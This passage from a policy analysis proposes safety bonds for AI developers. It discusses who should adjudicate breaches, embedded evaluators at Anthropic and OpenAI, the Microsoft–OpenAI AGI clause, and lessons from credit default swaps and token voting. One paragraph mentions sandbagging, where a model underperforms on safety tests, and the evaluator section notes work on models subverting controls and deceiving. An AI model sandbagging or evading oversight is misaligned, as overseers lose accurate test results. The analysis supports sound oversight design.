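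| Google, Deep Think | Keeps its money for lack of proof | Forfeits unless it filed records of tests on the updated model |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Keeps its money | Keeps its money, but the old tests bind it for another 90 days |

A drafter could add a maximum score to cover a case like xAI's, but the developer would then have a reason to choose the setting that gives the lowest score. Item 8 could have helped with OpenAI's dispute if the schedule had also listed safeguards, because OpenAI would have had to raise the ambiguity before releasing the model.

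The clause also does little about lazy testing, since staff can log the required hours without trying hard. The list of failed tasks helps a little, because a reviewer may notice that the model failed something easy. Otherwise, lazy testing is mostly an unattributable fault, and the bond gives the developer no reason to do more than the minimum.

Thorough testing can mislead too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework recognizes the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on safety tests than it would in real use. If that happened, the developer would have kept its promise and its records would be in order, but the test result would be wrong.

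Frozen tests go out of date. OpenAI reworked its cybersecurity tests repeatedly between April 2025 and February 2026, partly to remove tasks that had become trivial for its models. Item 3 lets a developer add harder tests freely but does not require it to. The clause also does not require anyone to look for dangers that the schedule leaves out. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% for committing to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

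Finally, the clause takes effect only when a model is released, but a developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before that. The safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute were meant for this kind of use. Item 2 could easily be reworded to cover internal use. But outsiders can't see when internal use begins, as they can with a release, so the trigger would again depend on a fact that only insiders know.

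## Who decides that a breach has happened

In the running example, the developer forfeits 5% of its deposit for each test with a material breach. Someone has to decide whether a flood in a data center excuses lost logs, or whether the company released the version it tested. The developer and the beneficiary will often disagree on these questions, because tens of millions of dollars depend on each answer.

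### What an adjudicator needs

An adjudicator needs access to the evidence, including records the developer would rather keep secret, and enough competence to distinguish a serious gap from untidy paperwork. It must be independent of both sides and willing to rule against a powerful company. It must also work quickly, because a developer that skips its tests gains its four-week lead immediately.

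An adjudicator's unwillingness to rule against the developer can make forfeiture unlikely even when breaches are detected reliably. The chance of forfeiture after a breach, p, is the chance that a fact-finder notices the breach multiplied by the chance that the adjudicator then rules against the developer. If fact-finders notice 80% of breaches and the adjudicator rules against the developer in a quarter of those cases, p is 0.2. Perfect detection would raise p only to 0.25, while keeping detection at 80% and having the adjudicator rule against the developer in three-quarters of cases would raise it to 0.6.

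| Adjudicator | Access to evidence | Competence | Independence | Speed | Willingness to rule against a powerful firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | High, once a case is under way | Low without expert witnesses | High | Years | High, but wary of penalties |
| Arbitrators | Fair | High if well chosen | Fair | Months | Fair |
| Regulator | High, with inspection powers | Fair | Fair | Weeks to months | Uncertain |
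| Expert panel | Whatever the contract grants | High | Fair, in a small field | Weeks | Fair |
| Resident evaluators | Very high | High | Low while the host controls access | Days to weeks | Unknown with money at stake |
| Industry committee | Low | High | Low | Days | Low |
| Token holders | Public information only | Low | Low | Days | Depends on who holds the tokens |

A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. But few judges know how a dangerous-capability test works, so they depend on experts the two sides hire. Courts are also slow. In the *L & A* bridge case, the supplier finished its work in May 1988 and the appeals court ruled in 1994.

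In arbitration, the parties can choose arbitrators who understand testing and can keep the hearing private, which matters to a developer with trade secrets. Arbitrators have less power than courts to get evidence from outsiders, such as former employees. They may also want to be chosen again. A developer that posts a deposit before every release could appear in many cases, while a customer might appear in only one, so an arbitrator has more reason to please the developer. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award, which saves time but leaves mistakes in place.

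A regulator with inspection powers can look at the records without the developer's consent. It may still not want to act, as with the mining regulators that left bonds uncollected. It also competes for staff with the companies it supervises, which pay far more.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

For almost seven years, large sums in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on a vague trigger, artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the two companies' statements.

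When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, and OpenAI could declare on its own that it had built AGI, even though it stood to gain from doing so.

A later agreement, signed in 2023, narrowed the definition. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under this agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but someone would still have to forecast whether the systems could generate that much.

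In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, but did not name the members or explain how the companies would choose them (OpenAI, 2025). The new agreement also left less for the panel to decide. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including those that OpenAI built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Press reports put that share at 20%, which would be $4 billion on yearly revenue of $20 billion.

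The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed. On April 27 they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison reads this as the end of the clause. The panel had existed on paper for six months but had nothing to rule on, because OpenAI had never publicly declared AGI.

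The history suggests that Microsoft and OpenAI, both with good lawyers, did not want billions of dollars to depend on a contested judgment. They first took the decision away from the interested party, then reduced the sums at stake, and finally removed the trigger. That last step may instead have been one part of a larger trade, since the April deal also ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's license and Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI.

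The panel in this clause never heard a case, so the clause is not evidence that expert panels fail. Whether a company has built AGI is also a much harder question than whether it ran test 14, and a panel that can't reliably answer the first might still reliably answer the second. The incentives differed too, since OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI, whereas a developer with a safety bond loses money if anyone declares a breach.

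Microsoft and OpenAI could drop the clause because nobody else had a say in it. A developer and a friendly beneficiary could likewise agree to cancel a safety bond just before an awkward ruling, even though the bond protects the public. The contract should therefore require a body outside the deal to consent to any cancellation, or a statute should fix the bond's terms.

### Evaluators inside the developers

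Until recently, no outsider had enough access to a developer's records to tell a panel what had happened. That changed in the autumn of 2026, when two leading developers let outside evaluators work in their offices.

Anthropic acted first when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace and can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal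 AI Tools* (2026).

In its first report under this arrangement, published on November 5, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

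METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusion but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said the redactions protected information that could speed up its rivals. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

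OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their jobs and terms differ. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

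The other two have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

| Evaluator and host | What it can see | What it can publish | What the host controls |
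|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, and staff interviews | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Redaction of non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports, including the limits of its work | Redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
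| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Findings on released models, and which requests for access OpenAI declined | Approval of staff, redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |

Apollo can publish claims based on its discussions with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo establishes them independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can make the refusal public. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions.

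Critics say OpenAI has not kept chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Transluce agrees that its access is not employee-like. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

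These terms would work poorly for a fact-finder. In the running example, the most valuable witness is an employee who knows that a colleague skipped a test. Under Apollo's terms, that employee's account could stay secret unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other proof.

The evaluators also take part by invitation. California has begun to build an alternative. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), which draws on the governor's announcement, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The registry must open by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out audits that the laws cover.

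Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, this definition seems to include audits of whether they ran the tests they promised. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

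SB 813 could provide accredited fact-finders for a bond, but it does not give them authority to rule on private contracts. Until the registry opens, the parties would have to set their own criteria in the contract for who qualifies.

### Whether an evaluator would stay candid

METR has bluntly criticized its hosts when no deposit depended on its findings. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. It criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

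A subtler disagreement followed in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it conceded that the speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

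In its own assessment two months later, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If $2.2 billion had depended on whether the true number was above 2, even an honest evaluator with excellent access could not have said whether it was, and the evaluator's choice of method would have decided who got the money. Every methodological decision would have attracted lobbying and lawsuits.

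Companies can also put pressure on an evaluator by means other than money. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and computing credits. METR needs access most, and a company can withdraw it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its access and revoke any authority it has. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, likewise questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

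An evaluator could soften a report without being corrupt. If it believes its presence makes the company safer, it has a sincere reason to avoid a finding that would get it thrown out, especially over one skipped test on a model that seems harmless. Without a bond, a critical report hurts the company's reputation somewhat, and expelling the evaluator would hurt it more. With $2.2 billion at stake, expulsion could look like the smaller loss.

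The host could also respond more quietly, by redacting the records that prove the breach, refusing to confirm what an employee said, or advising its staff to say little. If the evaluator's *published* report triggered payment of the bond, the developer would therefore have some control over whether the bond paid out.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules for auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. False reports that a factory met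 the standard fell by about 80%, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Measurements are also easier to repeat for a chimney than for a safety test, although an evaluator can rerun a test if it has the same version of the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from a developer. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors. The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet technically or organizationally feasible. A fact-finder in late 2026 is therefore much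 more likely to catch a missing record than a skillful forgery.

### How the swap market rules on defaults

Traders of credit default swaps have years of experience with disputes over whether a payout is due. In these contracts, one side pays a regular fee, and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. Since 2009, regional committees of financial firms have decided whether a default, or "credit event", has occurred. Each committee has 15 voting members, ten dealers and five investment firms. A ruling usually needs 12 votes, and a question that falls short can go to outside reviewers.

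In 2012, European governments wanted Greece's lenders to accept losses voluntarily, partly so that the swaps would not pay out. In February the Greek parliament passed a law that would let a majority of bondholders bind the rest. Traders asked the European committee whether that law, or a special deal that spared the European Central Bank from losses, was already a credit event. On March 1 the committee unanimously ruled that neither was. On March 9 Greece announced that it would use the law to force the remaining holders into the bond exchange, and the committee unanimously declared a credit event the same day. Sellers of the swaps paid out about $2.5 billion.

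The first ruling alarmed investors who feared that Greece could impose losses without triggering the swaps. The two decisions are consistent, though, because the government gained the power to coerce its lenders in February but did not use it until March. The committee could act within hours because the facts were public and the definition was detailed.

Members of a committee that rules on credit default swaps may hold swaps on the borrower they are judging. This conflict of interest is limited because a dealer usually has both bought and sold protection, and the firms on a committee rarely all want the same answer. A committee of AI developers would lack that balance, because all its members would have deposits at risk and would benefit from a lenient precedent. They could also see the evidence only if the accused company showed its testing records to its rivals.

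Another weakness is that a party who profits from a default can try to arrange one, as happened with the American homebuilder Hovnanian. GSO, a credit fund owned by Blackstone, had bought swaps that would pay if Hovnanian defaulted. It offered the company cheap financing on condition that it miss an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds that Hovnanian's own subsidiary held. Hovnanian could afford the payment but missed it on May 1, 2018. A fund on the other side of the swaps had already sued, and the US derivatives regulator had warned that engineered defaults might be market manipulation. The two funds settled at the end of May, and Hovnanian paid the interest within its grace period, so the swaps did not pay out.

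If the grace period had expired, the committee would have faced a default that met the contract's wording but defeated its purpose. In 2019 the industry changed its standard terms so that a missed payment counts as a default only if it reflects or causes a decline in the borrower's finances.

A safety bond could attract similar schemes. For example, a trader who had bet against the developer's shares could pay an employee to delete the logs of a completed test, and the missing records would count as a breach. This scheme would fail if the reviewer had filed its own copy of the logs on the day the test ended. The adjudicator should also have the power to refuse a forfeiture that a claimant or its allies deliberately brought about.

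### A ruling by token vote

Blockchain projects often let the holders of a digital token settle disputes by voting. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, uses this method for contested results. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a small deposit, and anyone can dispute it. If the dispute continues, holders of a token called UMA vote, with more tokens giving them proportionally more votes. Voters earn a reward if they side with the majority and lose a little if they don't, so they profit by guessing how others will vote. The designers hope voters will choose the truth because it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on.

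In March 2025, Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. Token holders voted to settle the market as "yes", although the two governments had signed nothing. One holder cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules but refused refunds. The governments signed a deal on April 30, a month after the bet's deadline.

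Nobody has proved that the large holder voted to win a bet, and some voters may have sincerely read the news as an agreement. But the arrangement lets a wealthy participant buy influence over the result. The five million tokens were worth less than $10 million. If a similar vote decided whether a developer forfeited a $2.2 billion deposit, the developer, or a rival that wanted it to lose, could buy a large share of the votes for less than 1% of the deposit.

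Token holders were also judging a public event that newspapers had covered in detail. They would have no evidence about whether a developer had run a test, so they would tend to vote according to the developer's reputation.

### Separate jobs for the running example

No candidate in the comparison has all five qualities, but several have one that the others lack. Evaluators inside the company have the best access, and a panel that does not depend on the company for access can more easily rule against it. The invented developer's contract could combine them under these terms:

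1. *Fact-finder.* A public body draws a team of evaluators by lot from an accredited pool and appoints it for three years. The team sees everything that the clause requires the developer to record and can interview any employee in private. It reports facts, such as "there are no logs for test 14", and gives no opinion on forfeiture.
2. *Access.* The developer cannot dismiss the team. If it blocks access to the records of a test, the adjudicator treats that test as not run.
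3. *Referral.* Any report of a material gap goes to the adjudicator automatically, so no regulator or customer has to decide whether to accuse the developer.
4. *Adjudicator.* A panel of three decides: an expert in testing models, an experienced arbitrator and an auditor. None may hold shares in any developer, or have worked for one in the previous two years. They see the full evidence. The developer can redact only the public version of the decision, and cannot remove the result or the sum.
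5. *Custodian.* A bank holds the money and follows the panel's written orders. When a case begins, it freezes only the disputed share.
6. *Burden.* The fact-finder's report must show that a record is missing or falls short. The developer then has to prove any excuse, because it has the evidence.
7. *Deadlines.* The fact-finder reports within 14 days of release, or within 14 days of finding new evidence during the following year. The developer has seven days to correct factual errors, and the panel rules within 28 days of receiving the file.
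8. *Appeal.* Either side has 28 days to appeal to a court, on the grounds that the panel exceeded its powers, acted unfairly or made an obvious error. The custodian holds the forfeited money in the meantime and returns it with interest if the developer wins.

The 28-day period comes from British building adjudication, where disputes are usually simpler. It is realistic here only because the panel decides whether records exist and match the schedule, not whether the model is dangerous.

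The contract also has to set the standard of proof, meaning how sure the panel must be. Suppose the fact-finder refers 80% of real breaches to the panel, along with 20% of honest developers whose files look suspicious. A stricter standard protects more of the honest ones but lets more of the others escape. The rates at which the panel rules against each group are invented:

| Standard of proof | Rules against a real breach | Rules against an honest developer | p | q | Smallest bond | Yearly cost to an honest developer |
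|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 90% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.04 | $588 million | $53 million |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.01 | $678 million | $41 million |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 40% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.002 | $1.26 billion | $65 million |

The yearly cost again covers wrongful forfeiture and the lock-up. With these rates, the middle standard is cheapest for an honest developer, even though it needs a larger bond than the loosest one. The criminal standard costs the developer the most, even though it seems the most lenient, because the bond has to be larger to make up for the breaches that go unpunished. Other rates could change the order, so the first cases would be a reason to revisit the choice.

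Fees should be the same whatever the panel decides. Each developer in the scheme would pay a fixed annual charge into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators and the panel. Six evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, less than half a percent of a $678 million deposit. Panel members would get a retainer even in years without cases, so they would have no reason to prolong disputes or encourage new ones. None of the forfeited money would go to the fund.
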